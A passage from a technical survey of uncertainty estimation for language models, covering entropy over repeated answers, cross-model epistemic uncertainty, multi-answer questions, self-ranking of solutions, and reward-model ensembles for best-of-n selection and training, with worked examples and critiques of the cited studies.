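The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on arithmetic and 0.96 on the instructions with rules. The last figure is misleading because the "answer" there was a program's verdict on whether the response obeyed the rule, so the score already included a check for correctness. A system with such a program could use it directly to reject responses that break the rule.

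Arana and colleagues also used instability to decide when to ask a question again with an instruction to reason step by step. This raised accuracy to 92.3%, and asking again every time raised it to 100%. To reach 100%, the second attempt must have corrected every error and introduced none, which is improbable for multiple-choice questions on which GPT-4o-mini had scored 60%.

The main weakness of repetition is stable errors. In 40 cases, about 40% of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer five times, so the entropy was zero. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, consistently answered *The Gangster* instead of *The Kentuckian*.

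Repeating the prompt more often would catch only some of these errors. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 has a 59% chance of appearing in every one of five draws, but only a 4% chance of appearing in every one of thirty. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.999 still has a 97% chance of appearing in all thirty.

### Asking different models

Another model may not share the mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues use this idea to measure what they call epistemic uncertainty from text alone. They rate how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical answers, and calculate two averages for the model they are checking. Self-similarity compares the model's answers with each other. Cross-similarity compares them with answers from other models. Then

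aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic uncertainty = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total uncertainty = 1 − cross-similarity

The following cases use a single other model and count two answers as similar only if they name the same city.

| Model being checked | Other model | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Glasgow | Always Edinburgh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
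| Half Edinburgh, half Glasgow | The same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% Edinburgh, 40% Glasgow | Always Edinburgh | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

In the first row, repeating the prompt shows no uncertainty, and the conflict appears when the other model's answers are compared. In the second, the two models' answers vary in the same way, so the subtraction removes that variation. The third shows that the epistemic term can be negative. The total is the sum of the other two terms. Self-similarity cancels out in that sum, so the total depends only on how much the model's answers differ from those of other models.

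Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measure on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, school arithmetic, translation from German, and news summaries. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers were correct. To base both scores on the same number of answers, the researchers took two from each of the five models for the total score and ten from a single model for the repetition score.

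Averaged over the five models, the total score had a higher AUROC than repetition on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several documents), 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation. The epistemic term was most useful where repetition fails. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, the epistemic term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

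The gains are smaller in selective prediction. The table gives accuracy at 80% coverage for six of the tasks.

| Task | Repetition | Epistemic term alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Translation | 97.2% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA | 59.5% | 53.2% | 60.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

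On TriviaQA and AmbigQA, the epistemic term alone did much worse than repetition, probably because of the subtraction. A model that gives a different answer each time has low self-similarity, so its epistemic score is low even though its answers are likely to be wrong. The total score avoids this problem because it does not subtract anything for the model's own variation.

Across the tasks, the epistemic term detected errors better when the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72). It did worse when the models answered different questions correctly, because the other models may then be wrong where one is right. It also did poorly on news summaries, where many texts are acceptable. Hamidieh and colleagues name this as a limitation for any task with several distinct correct answers. If one model always answers "Name a city in Scotland" with Edinburgh and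 another with Glasgow, the scores are the same as in the first row of the earlier table, although both models are right.

The method also raised AUROC on SimpleQA for two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that the team tried many other, more complex ways of choosing the comparison models, but that taking models from different companies worked best.

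### Separating wording, knowledge and chance

Switching to another company's model changes so much at once that a different answer doesn't reveal its cause. Taparia and colleagues instead varied one thing at a time and calculated the entropy over semantic clusters in each case:

- For input uncertainty, GPT-5-nano wrote five paraphrases of the question, and the model answered each by greedy decoding.
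- For knowledge uncertainty, five LoRA adapters, trained with different random seeds, answered the original question by greedy decoding.
- For decoding uncertainty, one model answered the original question five times at temperature 0.7.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
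| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia questions, where missing knowledge should matter most, the knowledge score was no better than chance. A likely reason is that the adapters were nearly identical. They shared a frozen base model, were trained for one epoch at a low learning rate, and changed only two kinds of weight matrix. If all five gave the same answer to every question, the entropy would always be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5.

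Repeated draws from a single model, by contrast, did help find wrong answers on TriviaQA. The names of the three scores therefore describe what the researchers varied, which is not necessarily why the model was wrong. Taparia and colleagues also interpret a high input score as a sign of an ambiguous question, but their paraphrases all keep the original meaning, including any ambiguity. A model that always chooses the same reading would score zero even on an ambiguous question.

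They say that the three scores overlap and do not add up to a total. For example, an ambiguous question can also make repeated answers vary. Combining the scores was still informative on TriviaQA, where the failure rate was 17% when input and decoding uncertainty were both low and 83% when both were high.

The GSM8K results are harder to trust. The calibration error for Gemma's input score was 0.92, so the score and the actual failure rate were at opposite extremes for most problems. The mismatch may be due to how the software compared long worked solutions, not to the model's knowledge.

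### Why one correct answer makes the signal work

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why these signals work when a question has one correct answer and why they can fail when it has several. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution over correct answers, p\*. The expected loss has two parts:

cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

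H(p\*) is the aleatoric uncertainty of the question. The paper uses the KL divergence to measure epistemic uncertainty. Unlike mutual information, this divergence compares the model's distribution with the true one, so a confidently wrong model scores high. "Epistemic error" is therefore a clearer name for it.

If only one answer is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the epistemic error is −log p(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees a high error. Suppose there are two candidates and the model's entropy is at least 0.9 bits. Neither candidate can have a probability above about 0.68, so whichever is correct, the epistemic error is at least 0.55 bits. The general bound is

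epistemic error ≥ −log α

where α is the highest probability that any candidate can have at that level of entropy. With more candidates, the same entropy allows a higher α, so the bound is weaker.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because the model may be confident in the wrong answer. But a model with a low average loss cannot make this mistake often. Suppose the entropy is below 0.29 bits, which means that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the correct one has at most 0.05, and the loss is at least 3.0 nats. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats, at most a tenth of the questions can have such errors. If 80% of questions fall below the entropy threshold, at least 87.5% of those have a low epistemic error. In general, this share is at least

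1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P)

Here L is the average loss, γ is the lowest probability the top answer can have when a question is below the threshold, and P is the share of questions below the threshold. The bound applies to a large group of questions and does not show which confident answers are wrong.

The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Mutual information is part of the entropy of the average prediction, so high mutual information implies that the average prediction has high entropy and therefore high epistemic error. If the members are accurate on most questions, low mutual information usually goes with low error.

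### Why several correct answers break the link

When p\* can have any shape, the guarantees no longer hold. Suppose the model gives Edinburgh and Glasgow a probability of 0.5 each. The epistemic error is zero if the true distribution is also half and half, but 1 bit if only Edinburgh is correct. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this prediction can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove that for every possible prediction over K candidates, one true distribution makes the error zero and another makes it at least log K.

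Ensembles have the same problem. If one member always answers Edinburgh and another always answers Glasgow, mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two members. But if the true distribution is half and half, their average is right. However strongly an ensemble's members disagree, its average would have zero error if it equaled the true distribution.

This result applies only to the average of the members. In the example, each member gives no probability to an answer that is correct half the time. Their disagreement reveals this defect in the individual members, and averaging removes it. A user who will receive an answer from only one member may still want to know about the defect, though either city would be acceptable if the user just asked for one.

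To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues calculated concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher epistemic error. A concordance of 0.5 is chance. The questions came from three datasets. TriviaQA questions have one correct answer, MAQA questions ask for one of several correct answers, and AmbigQA questions have several answers because their wording is ambiguous. The ensemble consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They tested both the base versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests.

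| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Entropy over semantic clusters | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information was among the best scores on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. On questions where the true distribution was spread most evenly over the correct answers, several scores tended to be higher when the model's error was lower, because high entropy was a sign that the model had matched that distribution.

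Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 for questions with several correct answers. The method adds a possible answer to the prompt and repeats the question. If the model has learned the subject well, its answer probabilities should stay the same, but otherwise the suggestion should change them more. For example, when the prompt is "Name a city in Scotland", suggesting Glasgow should not stop a model that has learned Scottish cities from answering Edinburgh. Tomov and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. In their test, iterative prompting did about as well as ordinary entropy.

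### Estimating the true distribution from text

The test requires a true probability for every correct answer. Tomov and colleagues estimated these from how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia:

1. Rewrite the question so that it asks for exactly one answer, and extract a keyword from it.
2. Find all passages that contain both the keyword and a given correct answer. The index had about 65 million passages, with an average length of about 65 words.
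3. Have a language model check whether each passage actually states the fact, using at most 1,000 passages per answer.
4. Divide the count for each answer by the total for all the correct answers.

For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers discarded questions if any correct answer had a count of zero, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Two other large text collections gave similar distributions and results.

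The weakness is the assumption that a model should name each answer as often as Wikipedia does. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its epistemic error is about 0.89 nats because it never says "Anna". (The calculation gives missing answers a probability of 0.01 to avoid infinite values.) On a question with one correct answer, a model would have the same error if it gave that answer a probability of 0.41.

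This matters most for the instruction-tuned models, which gave a single answer to most questions. Tomov and colleagues count this as a failure to represent the distribution. They argue that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies of its training data, so any gap is due to incomplete learning. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution. But always answering "Elsa" is not a failure for someone who wants the name of one princess. Concordance near 0.5 therefore means that a score does not predict how well a model matches text frequencies, though the score may still predict whether the answer is correct.

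Another problem is that the formula for the model's own distribution, as written, weights each of thirty sampled answers by its probability. This counts likely wordings twice, as described at the start of this section.

### Testing correctness instead

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used correctness as the standard. They wrote three versions of 539 questions. One version has a single correct answer, another accepts any one of several, and the third omits a key detail, so it can't be answered without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores, each based on a single model's output, on five models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1.

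Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, is 0 if refusing the most uncertain questions is no better than refusing at random, and 1 if the score ranks the answers perfectly. The last column includes both questions with one correct answer and questions that need clarification. A response to a question that needs clarification counts as correct only if it is a request for clarification.

| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
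|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over semantic clusters | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic density combines an answer's probability with its similarity to other sampled answers. On questions with several correct answers, the entropy score lost about a quarter of its value and stated confidence lost more than half. Neither fell to zero, so both signals are evidently still of some use on such questions.

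The loss occurs because a score based on probability rises with the number of correct answers. If a question has N equally valid answers and the model divides all its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log-probability of log N. Repeated answers also disagree more often. On unclear questions, by contrast, the models almost never asked for clarification. They consistently answered one interpretation, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

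Asking models to list all the correct answers can restore some of the signal. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), the source of the multi-answer questions in both of these tests, did this and found that the consistency of repeated lists predicted correctness across models and tasks. For Mistral 7B on factual questions, the AUROC of next-token entropy was 0.690 on questions with one correct answer and 0.687 on those with several, though for Qwen1.5 7B it fell from 0.718 to 0.644. Only one complete list is fully correct, so differences between lists are more likely to be mistakes.

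*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to probabilities. Each answer gives a whole distribution, such as an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain, and the method compares these distributions. Spread within one distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between distributions can show that the model is unsure which one is right.

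### Harmless and harmful changes of rank

Suppose five ensemble members answer "What is the capital of Scotland?" and three rank Edinburgh first while two rank Glasgow first. They split the same way on "Name a city in Scotland". Top-1 agreement and vote entropy are therefore the same for both questions. If their probabilities also match, so do mutual information and every other measure of disagreement, and interval dominance lists the same candidates.

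But two members are wrong about the capital and none is wrong about the city. A swap between two correct answers is harmless to a user who needs only one of them. A swap between a correct answer and a wrong one changes whether the user gets a correct answer. A swap between two wrong answers, such as Glasgow and Aberdeen for the capital, doesn't affect correctness but is still evidence of ignorance. These cases can't be told apart from the rankings alone, because the rankings don't show which candidates are correct.

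Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, had already proposed a way to add this information. Their measure, PROBAR, is the total probability that a model gives to adequate answers. They sample N answers, have a judge decide whether each is an adequate response to the prompt, and calculate

PROBAR = (number of adequate answers) / N

The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. Suppose that of ten answers, four are Edinburgh, three Glasgow, two Dundee and one London. Nine are adequate answers to "Name a city in Scotland", so PROBAR is 0.9. Only the four Edinburgh answers are adequate for the question about Scotland's capital, so PROBAR is 0.4. The entropy is 1.85 bits for both questions. PROBAR can also detect a stable error, since ten identical wrong answers score zero if the judge recognises the mistake.

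Ilia and Aziz tested the measure on OPT, an older family of open models, using versions with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks were questions about a passage, AmbigQA questions without a passage, and prediction of the next word in a text. PROBAR predicted errors better than entropy over meanings in nearly every comparison, including on passage questions with one clear answer. The two did about equally well on AmbigQA with the 13-billion-parameter model. Answers to the AmbigQA questions varied mostly in wording, so PROBAR had few distinct correct answers to add up.

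They also checked whether poor clustering explained entropy's weakness. On 50 ambiguous questions about passages, they replaced the automatic clusters with groups made by hand, and PROBAR with an automatic judge still did better than entropy. This supports their argument that variation in meaning is a poor sign of error when several meanings are acceptable, even with perfect clusters.

PROBAR's main weakness is its dependence on the judge. When a passage contains the answer, the judge can check each response against it. On AmbigQA, the judge had to rely on what it had learned in training, so if it had learned the same error as the model being tested, it would accept the same wrong answer every time. In the passage test, the judge was Mistral Nemo, which is newer and more capable than the OPT models, so some of PROBAR's advantage may come from the judge's greater knowledge. If such a judge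 is available, using it to answer the question directly might work better.

PROBAR is also too high when a question is ambiguous. For "What is a date?", Ilia and Aziz count an answer as adequate if it fits any plausible reading, so descriptions of the fruit and of a romantic meeting both raise the score. Either answer is fine if the user would accept any reading. But a user who meant the fruit has no use for the other answer, and the system should ask which meaning was intended.

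Other researchers try to recognise such questions directly. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) give a set of conflicting answers to a second language model. This model judges whether the conflict comes from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both, and names the missing facts. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that information about a question's ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, but its method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity.

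*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes detecting ambiguity by listing the plausible interpretations of a question and measuring their spread before generating any answers. This also saves computation when the system ends up asking the user what they meant. The paper argues that if each interpretation leads to a different answer, the answers add no information beyond the interpretations. If the model lacks knowledge, the answers can mislead, because it may give the same answer under every interpretation or different answers under a single one.

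## Judging written answers: repeated comparisons and several reward models

The counting methods in the last section ignore differences in quality between answers that reach the same result. To rank answers by quality, a system needs a judge, which may be the model that wrote them, another language model, or a network trained on human preferences. The judge's ranking can also be unstable, changing when the judge repeats its comparisons or when a differently trained judge is used.

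### A model that ranks its own solutions

Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, measure how consistently a model ranks its own solutions to a problem. Their method has six steps:

1. The model solves the problem five times at temperature 0.7, each time with a different prompt. The prompts tell it to check its work, think aloud, answer guiding questions, split the problem into parts, or start from a simpler analogy.
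2. A program picks four pairs of solutions at random, such that the pairs connect all five solutions. Such a set of pairs is called a spanning tree, and five solutions have 125 of them.
3. The same model, now at temperature 0, reads each pair and decides which solution is better.
4. The Bradley–Terry model turns the four verdicts into a score for each solution.
5. PageRank turns the scores into shares that add up to one.
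6. Steps 2 to 5 run five times with new trees, which takes 20 comparisons in total.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each solution i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

This is softmax with two candidates. The verdicts on a tree cannot contradict each other, so the best-fitting scores would be infinitely far apart. The method keeps them finite by subtracting half the sum of the squared scores from the quantity it maximises.

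PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, scores each solution by the fraction of time a random walker spends on it. The walker moves from one solution to another, favouring those likely to beat the current one, but at each step has a 15% chance of jumping to a random solution instead. For example, if solution A wins all four comparisons in a trial, its score is 0.94 and the others' scores are −0.24. A then has a 76% chance of beating any one of them, but its PageRank is only 0.25, compared with 0.19 for each of the others. If A loses all four comparisons, its PageRank is 0.13.

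Let π₁ to π₅ be the PageRank shares from the five trials. Their entropy splits in the same way as the entropy of an ensemble's predictions:

H(average of the πₘ) = average of the H(πₘ) + instability across trials

The first term on the right is the ambiguity within a trial, which is high when no solution stands out. The second is high when different trials favour different solutions.

### Ranking five identical wrong answers

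In one of the arithmetic problems, the correct answer was 100,001, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −99,999 all five times, so the entropy of the answers was zero. The solutions still differed. Four miscounted a row of minus signs, and one of these repeated the mistake in a check. The fifth misread how the signs were grouped.

The model preferred the first of these solutions to the second in two trials and the second to the first in two others, citing clarity for both preferences. A judge at temperature 0 should normally repeat its verdict on an identical prompt, so the reversals may come from showing the two solutions in a different order. The PageRank of one solution, which contained no check, ranged from 0.055 to 0.212. For another problem, where all five solutions were correct, the judge never reversed a verdict.

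Chaudhury and colleagues report an instability across trials of 0.035 nats for the wrong solutions and 0.001 for the correct ones. Recalculating it from their published PageRank shares gives about 0.024 and 0.002, a smaller but still clear contrast. The 0.055 is also puzzling, because under the stated Bradley–Terry settings even a solution that loses all four comparisons gets 0.13. The example may come from TrueSkill, another scoring method they tested, which gives more weight to verdicts the judge is confident about.

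Wrong solutions might be harder to rank because they have different flaws and the verdict depends on which flaw the judge notices, though two hand-picked examples cannot establish this.

### Results on five models and eight benchmarks

The researchers tested five models on six sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and on the multi-document questions of HotpotQA. They combined the entropy of the answers with the instability score, the ambiguity score or the total of the two. The table shows the best of these three combinations for two of the models. The numbers summarise accuracy over all coverage levels, and higher is better.

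| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer entropy | Claude Sonnet 4.5, combined | Qwen 3 32B, answer entropy | Qwen 3 32B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Synth (generated arithmetic) | 0.650 | 0.663 | 0.380 | 0.393 |
| MATH-500 | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.871 | 0.889 |
| AMC-23 | 0.955 | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.821 |
| AIME-24 | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.414 | 0.428 |
| HotpotQA | 0.839 | 0.742 | 0.787 | 0.778 |

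Most of the gains in mathematics were one or two points. A few were much larger, including 13.4 points for Amazon Nova Premier on AMC-23 and 12.0 points for Qwen on AIME-25. The Qwen gain depends heavily on which combination is used. The three combined scores were 0.203, 0.282 and 0.328, compared with 0.208 for answer entropy alone. AIME-25 has only 30 questions, so a few of them can change the result.

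The rankings can also add little in this test, because it counts a question as a failure if any of the five solutions is wrong. If two solutions give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so any entropy above zero guarantees a failure. The rankings can therefore only help to find questions where all five solutions give the same wrong answer, and to order the questions where the answers differ.

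On HotpotQA, the five prompts led to nearly identical solutions. For a question about the university where a singing group had formed, all five solutions identified the group and then reported that the documents did not name the university. The judge's stated confidence was mostly 50 to 52 on a scale where 50 means no preference, and every PageRank was between 0.195 and 0.208. The instability was below 0.001 nats whether the answers were right or wrong. Combining such a score with a useful one mostly adds noise, which may explain why the combined score was worse for Claude.

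Instability across trials was higher on questions that the models got wrong, while ambiguity within a trial was higher on questions they got right. For Claude on MATH-500, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.37 for instability and 0.42 for ambiguity. *Structural Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, a companion article, interprets high ambiguity as a sign of several plausible ways to solve the problem. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because the two quantities add up to a total that cannot exceed log 5 (1.609 nats). The reported totals for the two arithmetic examples, 1.584 and 1.608, are close to that limit. If the total hardly varies, one quantity has to fall when the other rises, and their correlations with accuracy will have opposite signs.

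### Instability from comparing too few pairs

Each trial compares only four of the ten possible pairs, so the rankings can change between trials even if the judge's preferences stay the same. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. In one trial, the tree pairs A with each of the others. A gets a PageRank of 0.25 and the other four tie at 0.19. In the next, the tree pairs E with each of the others. E gets 0.13 and the other four, including A, tie at 0.22. The instability across these two trials is about 0.005 nats, which is higher than the figure for the five correct solutions above.

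The 20 comparisons would be enough to judge all ten pairs in both orders. Any contradictions would then come from the judge, not from the choice of pairs.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested whether the judge's verdicts matter by replacing them with random ones on Math-Synth. The average AUROC of the instability score fell from 0.806 to 0.568, so the judge's preferences contribute to the signal. For DeepSeek R1, however, the AUROC with random verdicts was still 0.747. Random verdicts contain no information about correctness, so much of the signal for this model must come from another part of the procedure.

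They do not claim that either component isolates epistemic uncertainty. A single network with fixed weights writes and judges all the solutions. Its preferences may be unstable because it has not learned to recognise a correct solution, or because the solutions are equally good. An experimenter needs several judges to learn whether other plausible weights would produce a different ranking.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

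A reward model is a network trained to judge responses. It is usually a language model with a different last layer, called a head, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x. Its training data consist of pairs of responses, with a label showing which one a person preferred. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to the rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

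Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among finished responses. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Two reward models can therefore give the same response very different rewards and still agree on every ranking. A study of disagreement between reward models has to separate these shifts from changes in ranking.

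Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, made this distinction. They partly trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its head, added nine more heads, and trained all ten on the same preference data. On four groups of test prompts, the variance of the ten rewards for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14, with a median above 3.8 in each group. The difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

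Part of this variation may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. With the stated learning rate and 2,060 training steps, the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.02, which is similar to the usual size of the starting weights. But all ten heads use the same frozen features, so their variation does not measure how much ten separately trained reward models would disagree.

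A variance also does not show how often the order changes, because that depends on the mean margin too. If the margin between two responses has a variance of 4 across members, about 31% of members reverse the order when the mean margin is 1, but only 2% when it is 4. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor the larger comparison described next reported how often two heads would choose different responses, so how often the top-ranked response changes between reward models is still an open question, though it would be easy to measure.

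### Comparing ways to sample reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

- 20 small networks that read the output of one frozen language model
- eight LoRA adapters
- 20 dropout patterns applied before the last layer
- a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a single linear head

Each method computes a mean reward r and an uncertainty u, usually the standard deviation across members, and forms an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. This is interval dominance again, but with a width adjusted through β instead of set by the lowest and highest values. It has the same weakness, since shifts common to both responses can make the intervals overlap even when every member agrees on the order. To reduce these shifts, the ensemble methods add a training penalty that keeps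 rewards centred on zero.

The main score rises with the share of confident correct preferences, CT, and falls with the share of confident wrong ones, CF. If w is the share of all preferences that are correct, the score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / (1 − w + 0.2w)

Suppose a reward model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 50 of the correct pairs and 5 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.46. If it were confident about five more of the wrong pairs, the score would fall by 0.14, while confidence about five more of the correct pairs would raise it by 0.06.

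The experiments trained reward models on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. The Gaussian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets.

The starting model mattered more than the method. The Gaussian head and the small networks leave the language model frozen, and they did well when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When it was a general-purpose model, the adapters and the dropout method did better because they also retrained its layers. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so some of their conclusions about uncertainty methods may partly reflect a poor starting point.

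*RewardUQ* does not test whether better intervals lead to better selections. It also tests only pairs of responses, whereas best-of-n selection picks the response with the highest reward from a longer list.

### Choosing a response when the judges disagree

Searching a longer list makes errors in the rewards more harmful. If a reward model overestimates some responses and underestimates others, the response with the highest reward is likely to be one that it overestimates, and the problem grows with the number of responses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound for rewards averaged over J judges. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the average overestimate of the selected response, apart from any shift common to all responses, is at most

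√(2v ln n), with v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the variance of each judge's error, ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and v is the variance of the error in the judges' average. With 16 responses and σ² = 1, the bound is 2.35 for one judge and 0.74 for ten judges whose errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.5, ten judges lower the bound only to 1.75. Averaging cancels only the errors that the judges don't share. Shared errors are the subject of the next section.

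A more cautious rule also penalises disagreement, for example by selecting the response with the highest value of

mean reward − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward models score three responses:

| Response | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 5, 1, 6 | 4.0 | 2.35 | 1.65 |
| B | 3.5, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
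| C | 2.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.65 |

Three of the five members rank A first, and A also has the highest mean, so both a vote and an average select it. The penalised rule selects B for any λ between about 0.27 and 10. B's mean reward is half a point lower than A's, but no member scores B below 3, while one scores A at only 1.

The rule can fail if the members also differ by a constant. Suppose each member adds its own constant to all three rewards, and these constants have a standard deviation of 6 and are unrelated to the rewards. No member's ranking changes, but the standard deviations rise to about 6.44 for A and 6.02 for B. At λ = 1, A now has a value of −2.44 and B −2.52, so the rule selects A again. Subtracting each member's average reward for the prompt before calculating the standard deviations avoids this problem.

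### Training with a penalty for disagreement

Banerjee and colleagues apply a similar penalty when they train a language model with a reward model. Such training normally increases the reward and penalizes the language model for moving its probabilities away from their starting values. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this penalty by the variance of the reward, so the language model changes less where the heads disagree.

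Their first example has three possible responses. The one with the lowest true reward also has the most uncertain estimate, so it sometimes appears to be the best. The starting model chooses each response with equal probability. In simulations, ordinary training produced a model worse than the starting model 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-weighted method.

They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with each method, using the ten heads as the reward model and a larger reward model to measure the true reward. Ordinary training made GPT-2 worse in 29% of runs and the new method in 5%. The new method therefore made training more reliable, but the mean true rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly.

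The experiment does not show that the benefit came from varying the penalty with the heads' disagreement. If the variances resembled those on the test prompts, which were about 3 or more, the new penalty was at least three times as strong as the ordinary one for nearly every response. A fair comparison would include ordinary training with a uniformly stronger penalty.

The method also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the rewards. In its theoretical form, the trained model favours responses with a high ratio of reward to variance. If two responses both have a reward of −2, with variances of 1 and 4, their ratios are −2 and −0.5, so the model favours the less certain one. Adding 4 to both rewards would reverse this preference, although Bradley–Terry training treats the two sets of rewards as equivalent.

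### Disagreement among people

Penalising disagreement between reward models makes sense if it reflects ignorance, but people also disagree about which response is better. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one true reward and treats differences between annotators as random noise in their choices. On this assumption, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build ensembles on the opposite assumption. They aim to match the share of reward functions that prefer one response to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the order probability should be 0.7. Their training procedure minimises the average squared difference between the two shares and does not require records of which annotator made which choice. They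 prove that an ensemble of size proportional to 1/ε can reduce this average to ε, so a close match does not require one reward function per person.

More training data would not make the members of such an ensemble agree, because a 70–30 split is the correct result. Penalizing disagreement would also remove responses that a minority strongly prefers. Halpern and colleagues instead suggest showing the user several answers, selecting the reward function that fits the user, or drawing one at random in proportion to its weight.

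An order probability of 0.7 can mean that the ensemble is uncertain about a unanimous preference or that it has correctly learned a 70–30 split among people. Several human labels for the same pair can distinguish these cases, because the labels will agree in the first and be divided in the second.

### Rankings that hardly change without the question

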